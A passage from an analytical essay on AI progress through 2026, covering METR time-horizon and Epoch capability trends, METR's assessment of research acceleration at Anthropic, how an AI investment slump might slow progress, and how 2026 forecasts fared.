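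Company revenue also seemed to accelerate around the same time, but this could be because a faster-growing company came to make up more of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts revenue growth at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company earns 100 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Similarly, in Epoch AI's pair of lines, the frontier bends upwards when the faster group overtakes the slower one, then settles at the faster group's rate.

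### Running out of long tasks

Any measure made of tasks becomes unreliable when the best models can do nearly all of the tasks. METR's January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The revision narrowed the uncertainty for Opus 4.5, but the upper limit was still 2.3 times the central estimate.

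The improved measurements were almost immediately too imprecise for the next models. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was double that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, which added to the impression of acceleration. But with so wide a range, the doubling could have been due to chance, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

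METR's revision also shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the period since 2024, mostly because estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for recent models rose. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old figures for the earliest models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how uncertainty about the time humans need for each task affects METR's results. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time is too low by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the growth rate is unaffected. The rate could still be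 distorted if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic tracks its own models with a version of the ECI called AECI. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from the company's chart that Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, so those 8 points would normally have taken about six months.

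The estimated acceleration depended on which model marked the start of the change. Anthropic calculated that growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change began with Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it began with Opus 4.6. The 67.4 figure is based on only two models, released two months apart.

A jump like this could be a level shift or the start of a trend change, and in April the two were almost impossible to tell apart. If growth had risen to 28.8 points a year after Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview should have scored 10.6 points more than Opus 4.5. If growth had stayed at 15.5 points a year and Mythos Preview had added a one-off 5.4 points, the gain would have been 11.1 points. By October the two predictions differed by about six points, enough to notice even when a single score can be off by two or three.

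The idea of a level shift, meaning a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, held up fairly well for the models Anthropic had released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi was always sceptical of this idea but grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for it.

Outside the benchmarks, disclosures of software flaws also surged. *The Epoch Brief* reports that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. Some of the increase is probably from flaws being found earlier than they otherwise would have been, since the first thorough search of old software will find flaws that had accumulated for years.

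### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The level shift looked weaker once METR had data on unreleased models. From August to October 2026, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and whether AI was the cause. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data included three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

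Adding unreleased models only at the recent end of a series could steepen it artificially, because they are ahead of public ones. The effect seems small. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. After redrawing the chart in several ways, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos combined with a smaller change in trend, to 1.63 times the old growth rate, also matched the data well.

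According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the company's later speed-up.

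METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes had probably been important in late 2025. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the pace of progress, unless either people overestimate the help they get or the slowest parts of research, such as waiting for experiments, have barely changed.

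Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. A doubling is the best available estimate for one company on well-specified tasks, not a measured fact about the whole industry.

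### Both measures in December 2026

The ECI frontier has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth on METR's time-horizon scale has not slowed either. On 20 November, METR published new results that included much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute, but there was no sign of this by November.

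The new results also cover work that a computer can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's records of its own research suggest a similar gap. The company estimates, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that agents working alone completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. If agents succeed on about half of tasks of that length, their horizon on real research is around three hours, less than a tenth of METR's figure of a working week. Naam bases a broader objection on this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasters have mistaken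 test performance for ability at real work and that the gap is widening.

Naam is right about the level, but the growth figures are more mixed. In October, agents completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, a higher share than they had managed seven months earlier on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at about that success rate had therefore more than doubled. Naam's evidence for a widening gap uses an 80% success rate from June to October, and Opus 4.5's results had already shown how differently the 50% and 80% horizons can move.

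In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. To people outside the field, this was far more visible than a few more points on an index. But it need not have required a jump in ability, because steady improvement can suddenly pass the threshold for solving a famous problem, just as it can for breaking the record for crossing the Atlantic.

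Mathematical proof is also an extreme case of work that a computer can check. That same autumn, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of the six, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

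## Whether a fall in investment would slow AI

AI shares fell in autumn 2026, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly half its market value between early October and 20 November. After the dot-com crash, internet use kept growing each year even though investment had collapsed. A fall in investment may slow AI more, because companies have so far had to buy much more computing power each year to train better models.

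### The fall in AI shares

Nvidia's shares closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges Nearly 8% in Steepest Drop Since April 2025*. By 20 November they were more than 47% lower, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026). They ended November at $152.55, 36% below the record.

The Nasdaq peaked on the same day and had fallen 18% by 20 November, according to CNN's *Wall Street sell-off wipes out Nasdaq's gains for the year*. It then rose 8.2% by the end of the month, according to AskTraders' *Nasdaq Gains on Monday but Wall Street Ends November Lower*. The Nasdaq lost only 3.8% over the month, though this was the worst November since 2008 for both it and the broader S&P 500, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 30* (2026). The S&P 500 had a worse month in March.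 At the end of November the Nasdaq was about 11% below its record, compared with 77% at the bottom of the dot-com crash. AI and chip shares had also fallen sharply in July, according to ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*, but Nvidia and the Nasdaq both set records in October.

Some causes were particular to Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, and the board was investigating whether he had compromised national security or revealed company secrets. Eight days later Reuters reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting. When the board reinstated Huang on 23 November, the shares had their biggest one-day rise in 23 years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*, but they fell again the next day.

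But nearly half of the fall had already happened by 5 November, a week before the resignation. The shares dropped to about $185 during trading that day, with no news about the company to explain it. Other chipmakers' shares fell too. AMD's lost more than a tenth, although the company had just reported that its data-centre sales had more than doubled, and the Nasdaq lost 5.5%. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) mentions rising interest rates, doubts about when the spending would pay off, and fears that states would restrict data centres after the midterm elections. Nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed, but one company's scandal clearly doesn't explain the whole fall.

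Nvidia's sales showed no sign of a slump. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that revenue in the quarter to 25 October was 103% higher than a year earlier. That quarter ended before the worst of the fall, so the figure doesn't show how customers reacted to it. But the company also raised its forecast for the following year when it published the results on 17 November. Three days later, the day the shares hit their low, METR published its finding that AI time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

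Share prices and AI capabilities moved in opposite directions for several weeks. This was possible because a share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, while a model released in November 2026 was built using chips its maker had bought or rented months earlier. Investors can therefore slow AI only by changing what companies can buy next.

### How companies pay for computing power

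Companies increasingly depend on lenders to fund their next purchases of AI infrastructure. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, a handful of technology companies that run enormous data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. In 2026 most of them spent more on AI infrastructure than their operations brought in, according to a European Central Bank review summarised in Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. They borrowed much of the difference.

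The US Federal Reserve's November report puts debt issued for advanced computing at $680 billion by October 2026, five times the total for all of 2023. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, adds that such debt makes up nearly a third of borrowing by financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6% three years ago.

Seven large technology companies also have more than $3 trillion of obligations that don't count as debt on their balance sheets. According to UA.News' *Fed finds over $3T in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*, about a third of this is rent on data centres that the companies have agreed to lease but not yet started using. The rest is contracts with guaranteed payments and promises to cover a lender's loss if chips or buildings lose their resale value. The total is a maximum, and it counts a payment due in ten years the same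 as one due tomorrow. It would be a mistake to add it to the companies' ordinary debt, which the Fed expects to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

On 26 November the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one area more likely to spread. It still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures after the autumn's fall. But the Bank had so far found only limited effects on other markets, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had also found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers.

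"Circular" financing means a supplier pays for its own sales. A chipmaker might invest $1 billion in a young cloud company, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The sale is real, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in a speech on 16 November that hyperscalers and chipmakers had invested over $100 billion in AI labs and cloud start-ups in this way. That is the total to date. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the latest quarter alone, so these investments can't explain most of the demand for chips. The effect of guarantees is harder to judge, because they let weaker companies borrow money they could not have raised alone.

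### From dearer loans to weaker models

A long slump would reach the technology in stages. The delays below are rough estimates, counted from the start of the slump.

| Stage | Likely delay | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer borrowing | Weeks to months | Lenders can change their terms at once, but old loans keep their old terms |
| Fewer new data centres | One to two years | Companies have already signed leases and begun construction |
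| Slower growth in computing power | One to two years | Chips already on order still arrive |
| Fewer or smaller training runs | Months at a lab short of cash, otherwise about two years | Labs can favour training over other uses for a while |

The first stage had begun by November. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders had become reluctant to take on more AI debt and that some companies had shelved planned bond sales. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* reports that the Bank of England found private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system, had become more selective about data centres. The hyperscalers can probably absorb higher interest rates for some time. Smaller companies may get into trouble when they have to replace existing loans, many of which mature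 between 2027 and 2029.

There was much less sign of the second stage. In early November nobody had reported a customer cancelling an order with Nvidia. Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity from suppliers, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and expected to use $203 billion of that in the financial year ending in January 2028. These contracts don't oblige anyone to buy the finished chips, but Nvidia has to pay for the parts anyway, which gives it a good reason to cut prices rather than leave the parts in a warehouse. Computing power might therefore keep growing for a year or more after customers became cautious.

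Some of Nvidia's customers are more exposed to a fall in investment than others. Its sales to hyperscalers rose 71% in a year, while sales to AI cloud companies and other businesses nearly tripled and now make up 44% of its data-centre revenue. This second group includes many of the start-ups that depend on outside money, so its demand could shrink first if lenders withdrew.

A slump could also slow an AI lab directly, even while the world's data centres kept growing. A lab that could no longer raise money would have to cover its bills from customer revenue, so it would probably protect the computing power that serves customers. The computing power left for experiments and training new models could then shrink within months. A richer rival might rent the capacity the lab gave up, perhaps at a discount, in which case progress at the frontier would slow less than the lab's own.

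### If computing power doubled every 14 months

If AI companies' computing power has been doubling every 7 months and a slump lengthens this to 14, annual growth falls from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold. After two years, companies have 3.3 times as much computing power as at the start, instead of 10.8 times. These doubling times are illustrative, but the 7-month figure is fairly close to the doubling time of about 9 months implied by Epoch AI's estimate that raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

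This slowdown could happen without a crash in spending. If computing power grows from 100 units to 328 in a year, companies have bought 228 units. Growing at the slower rate would take them to 594 the next year, which requires another 266. Chips' performance per dollar has been improving by about 49% a year, so those 266 units would cost around 22% less than the previous year's 228. After that, spending would have to grow again, by about 22% a year, to keep the doubling time at 14 months.

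American telecoms carriers cut their spending by about half after 2000. If AI companies immediately halved their spending on chips and kept it at that level, computing power would still double about every 20 months, because each dollar would buy more of it every year. This estimate ignores the fact that old chips go out of service and assumes that chips improve steadily.

To get from computing power to capability, we need an assumption. The simplest is that each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. Let $s$ be the share of that rise that comes from growth in computing power, and suppose that better methods go on supplying the rest at the old rate. Computing power now doubles half as often, so the index rises each year by

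$$14\left(1-\frac{s}{2}\right) \text{ points.}$$

| Share of progress from computing power | Points a year after the slowdown | Time to gain 28 points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 4 years |
| Half | 10.5 | 2 years 8 months |
| A quarter | 12.3 | 2 years 3 months |

Without a slowdown, a gain of 28 points would take two years. It is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Nobody knows the value of $s$. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that other factors matter a good deal. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, and both the experiments and the AI agents that help with them need computing power. If a shortage of computing power slowed that research as much as it slowed training, the first row would apply, no matter how much progress comes from clever ideas. The slowdown could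 be even worse if labs had to use a growing share of their chips to serve customers.

Even in the first row, progress slows but does not stop. If the same assumption holds for METR's time horizon, its doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.2, only a little longer than the average of about six and a half months since 2019. The slowdown would also take a while to become visible, because it would begin when growth in computing power slowed, not when shares fell, and companies release models some months after training them.

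### Debt, unused capacity, lifespan and revenue compared with 2001

Telecoms companies were more fragile in 2001 than today's hyperscalers, which have large profitable businesses besides AI. Barr said that the hyperscalers' investment and debt since 2020 had not yet overtaken those of the telecoms boom, but might do so soon. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter 2026) quotes him as "less concerned about direct losses" because the debt behind the AI boom was still limited. Onwurah, the former telecoms engineer, thinks that debt exposure is already considerably larger than in 2001. Part of the disagreement may be about whether to count off-balance-sheet obligations, which are several times the size of the hyperscalers' ordinary debt. A company that guarantees a debt has to pay only if the borrower doesn't, which is most likely in a downturn that also hurts the rest of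 the company's business.

Unused capacity was the clearest sign of trouble after the telecoms boom, when almost all the installed fibre lay idle. The evidence about AI data centres is less direct. Chip sales that double in a year don't look like the result of a similar glut, but they can't rule one out, because carriers also kept building while their networks were mostly empty. More efficient AI models could also leave data centres idle, much as better equipment did with fibre, though so far people have responded to steep falls in the price of using AI by using much more of it. Barr thought that demand might use all the capacity under construction "and then some", but would not predict it.

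Fibre could lie unused for years and still work when someone needed it, but Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) gives AI hardware a useful life of only four to six years. The European Central Bank points out that many of the debts will last longer than the chips they pay for. A company could then owe money on equipment that no longer earned any. Power lines and substations last longer, but Barr doubts that all of them would be useful if AI demand were lower than expected.

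If investment fell, the short life of chips would matter little at first. When computing power doubles every 7 months, about 70% of it is less than a year old, so very little would wear out in the first years of a slump. People could go on using existing models, just as they went on shopping online after 2001. Failure to replace old chips would become a serious problem only after three or four years. In the meantime, a surplus of computing power could help researchers by making it cheaper. But training much better models might require far larger data centres than anyone was willing to build, so the dot-com crash is a better guide to what would happen to the use of AI than to how much the best models would improve.

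Revenue is the main reason to think that the AI boom is sounder than the telecoms boom was. American telecoms companies invested about $120 billion in 2000, around 1.2% of GDP, according to *Will data centers crash the economy?* (Smith, 2025). Internet connections brought in less than $25 billion that year, although the same investment also served telephone customers. Revenue at the leading AI companies, by contrast, was already large and grew 4.7-fold in 2025. Nvidia's competitors are also selling far more chips, so the evidence of demand doesn't depend on the accounts of a company under investigation.

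But chips are a cost to the companies that buy them, and they or their customers have to earn that money back. Onwurah cites an estimate that AI companies will need more than $2.5 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 to justify their spending. ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence* reports that Goldman Sachs analysts found that executives at about two-thirds of large American companies discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but most gave no specific evidence of higher productivity. Companies might well be getting benefits that they can't yet measure, as many did with computers, but lenders may stop funding AI before those benefits show up in the statistics.

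Investors could also lose money even if demand for AI is real. EconoFact calls this a profitability bust, in which the technology works but competition passes most of the gains to customers. The European Central Bank similarly warns that cheaper models could undercut today's leaders. Investment might then fall because AI had become good and cheap, leaving the companies best placed to train the next generation of models with less money to do so.

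## Forecasting AI over the next one to three years

A slump in investment would probably take a year or more to affect the best AI models, so a forecast for 2027 depends mostly on whether the current trend in capability continues. Some forecasters extend the trend, some expect it to flatten soon, and others ask how long such trends usually last. Several made predictions for 2026 specific enough to check.

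### Extending the trend

In September 2025, when many people were still disappointed with GPT-5, the Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser published an essay called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared people who doubted AI with people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because cases were still few, even though they were growing exponentially. The length of tasks that AI models could complete, as measured by METR, had been doubling about every seven months. Results on GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks from 44 occupations, suggested similar progress outside programming. Schrittwieser saw no sign of a slowdown in either, so he predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year.

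Both predictions did well on the tests he had used. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, although at 80% success even Claude Mythos Preview managed only about four hours, according to Naam. On GDPval, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July 2026 graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. But those graders were AI models, and GDPval's tasks are much better defined than most jobs. On the tasks from Epoch AI's own office, models newer than Fable 5 still fell short of what it expects from an employee.

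The comparison with COVID-19 also shows where trend extension fails. On 20 March 2020 the United States had about 19,000 confirmed cases, and the number was doubling roughly every three days. Extending that trend for a week gives 96,000 cases, close to the true figure of about 100,000. Extending it for six weeks gives 311 million, almost the whole population, when the true figure was about 1.1 million. The one-week forecast covered 2.3 doublings and the six-week forecast covered 14. At recent rates, AI's time horizon doubles about 3 times in one year and 8 to 10 times in three, so a one-year AI forecast resembles the one-week COVID forecast, and a three-year forecast is close to the six-week one.

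Epidemiologists also knew that growth in infections would eventually slow because people would stay at home and fewer would be left to infect, but AI forecasters have no comparable theory of why AI progress would slow.

### An S-curve fitted in February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's data to argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was just as plausible. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found that it had passed its inflection point, after which yearly gains get smaller, on 6 June 2025. METR had said that such a curve would not reach that point until far in the future.

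An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. The best models of spring and summer 2025 had horizons of about an hour and a half to two hours, so this curve implied a ceiling of three to four hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at almost five hours when the paper appeared, but that measurement was too uncertain to settle much. Opus 4.6 was clearer evidence, because even the bottom of its range was above five hours. By November 2026 the best models could complete tasks about a working week long, roughly ten times the implied ceiling. METR changed its tasks during the year, but its January revision shifted GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, so new tasks can't explain a gap this large.

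The curve bent so early partly because of how Ge and colleagues fitted it. METR works with the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts the same for any model. Ge and colleagues instead minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 20% error is about a minute for GPT-4 and 35 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and squaring makes the second error count about a thousand times as much. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. METR gives another reason to distrust such fits. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

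Their second model is more interesting. It treats a model's time horizon $h$ as the product of two abilities,

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl(1+\gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr),$$

where $b$ is the ability of the basic language model at time $t$, $r$ is the extra ability from reasoning training, and the two $\gamma$s are constants. Each ability follows its own S-curve. The fit put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattened.

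Ge and colleagues also proved what happens when several such S-curves, spaced at regular intervals, are multiplied together. With three curves, the growth rate starts at 3 units, drops to 2 when the first curve levels off, then to 1, then to 0. The product can look roughly exponential for a long time, but its growth slows throughout unless a new curve is added.

For months nobody could check the July date against METR's main chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) notes that on 6 October the chart's last logged update was still from 8 May. The November results of Kinniment and colleagues then went against the forecast. If the 173-minute horizon of GPT-5.1 Codex Max had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about six hours by early July. A reasoning component halfway up its curve can add at most about one more doubling, so the forecasting model allowed for perhaps 12 hours,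 less than a third of a working week.

So both curves failed, although the idea behind the second could still be right. Ge and colleagues said progress would plateau without another breakthrough, and a defender could count very large models or AI-assisted research as one. But unless the forecast defines "breakthrough" in advance, it can never be wrong. To their credit, Ge and colleagues called their work an alternative to METR's forecast rather than a rebuttal, and asked people to judge both against later data.

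### How long do trends last?

The blogger Scott Alexander uses this paper as his main example in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but points out that we can't tell from this when it will happen. For years, the United Nations kept wrongly predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about growth in solar power.

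Alexander would rather forecast from an understanding of the process. The airspeed record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because the last type of engine had reached its limit and nobody wanted to pay for a better one, and a well-informed engineer and economist could have seen both coming. For a process that nobody understands, he falls back on Lindy's law, which says that a trend will typically last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend of age $T$ changes within the next $t$ years is

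$$\frac{t}{T+t}.$$

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years, though the estimate depends heavily on the start date.

| Trend dated from | Chance of a change within one year | Within two years | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, the start of large-scale training | 13% | 22% | 30% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning models | 31% | 47% | 57% |

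The second row seems to follow his rule more closely, because the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and progress on most measures of AI capability sped up in 2024. But the formula doesn't predict the direction of the next change, so the 47% chance of a change within two years includes the chance of another acceleration as well as that of a plateau.

His examples are also all of people who expected a slowdown too early. One could just as easily list people who expected growth to last too long, such as UUNet's executives and Shopify's chief executive. Exponential growth has no general tendency to continue. World population grew faster and faster for centuries, but its growth rate peaked in the 1960s, and the population has since risen by about a billion every 12 years, which is close to a straight line.

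A better argument for giving trends some weight is that people can usually see an obstacle to progress before they can see a way around it, so a forecaster who reasons only from known obstacles will tend to be too pessimistic. In late 2024 the limits of pre-training were real and well reported, but few readers understood how much reasoning training would add. Still, a new method may not arrive by the time the old one levels off, and a chain of S-curves can have flat stretches of any length between them.

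### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast the longest time horizon any model would have by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. A few weeks later, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast already felt much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

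The year will probably end somewhere between Cotra's two forecasts. Faisal reports a time horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, which is at the upper edge of Cotra's original range. Getting from there to 100 hours takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the recent rate. Cotra had good reasons to revise her forecast. She knew that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was extremely noisy, and she relied more on the model having solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Even so, she seems to have revised it too far in response to one strong result.

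Other forecasters were too cautious. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* comes from a group that studies how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the group had expected this horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for Anthropic, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3.

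Wiblin made two badly timed assessments. In January he explained why experts expected human-level AI to take longer than they had thought, just as opinion was starting to reverse. In July, with one more public model as evidence, he thought that Anthropic's progress had returned to its old rate after the jump with Mythos. He warned that he was relying on two data points two months apart, and METR's data on unreleased models later suggested that it had not.

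| Forecast | Result by early December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser: a full working day by mid-2026 | About 12 hours in February | Slightly too low |
| Ge and colleagues: a plateau, at about 12 hours on their second model | About 40 hours | Much too low |
| Planned Obsolescence, January: 24 hours by year's end | About 40 hours | Too low, but near the edge of the range |
| Planned Obsolescence, revised: over 100 hours | About 40 hours | Probably too high |
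| *METR Time Horizons*: slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | Doubling every 3.6 months | No sign yet, with a year to go |
| *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*: 30 minutes without written reasoning by about 2030 | Probably 15 to 40 minutes | About three years too late |

Most of these forecasts were too low, but the six are not independent tests. Five concern METR's time horizon, so one year of fast growth in that measure can make several look too cautious at once. They also cover only tasks that are easy to score. Naam compares forecasts with what happens inside AI companies and finds the forecasts too high. He estimates that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. These times are 33 and 41 times shorter, respectively, than estimates based on benchmarks. By the same comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times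 too high.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

The *AI 2027* group has revised its forecasts more openly than most forecasters. Its April 2025 scenario had AI passing human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later moved to slower forecasts, and by the end of 2025 his median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

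The forecasts then moved back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put his median at mid-2028. Part of the change came from the group's switch to METR's revised tasks rather than from new advances in AI.

In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The group also acknowledged that, contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects and survey results on how much the public cared about AI had barely changed. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, its members said that the research speedup from AI was about five months ahead of the scenario. Eli Lifland, another member, moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The August and November comparisons use different measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a reader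 who saw only the headlines would reasonably be confused.

Revising in both directions is a good sign, since a forecaster who always revises the same way should have seen it coming. The size of the revisions is more worrying. The group's August method shows why they can be so large. It measures how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a speed-up of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

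$$\log_2 19 \approx 4.2$$

doublings, or 21 months, so the date is about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date moves to late 2027. With a current speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as a rough lower limit, it moves to spring 2030. Nobody can measure these inputs well enough to rule out any of the three dates.

These forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revisions but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thinks those who changed their minds sharply should have done so months earlier. That may be true of some of them, but a three-year shift in the median after one heavily redacted report is at least partly a reaction to the latest news.

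### What earlier technologies suggest

The history supports wider forecast ranges than most trend lines include. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161. Over a year, that range implies growth of 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold. But the range mostly reflects uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks, and it assumes that the trend continues. Internet traffic grew almost tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996 and then only twofold a year, and even careful measurement during the burst would not have shown that the slowdown was coming.

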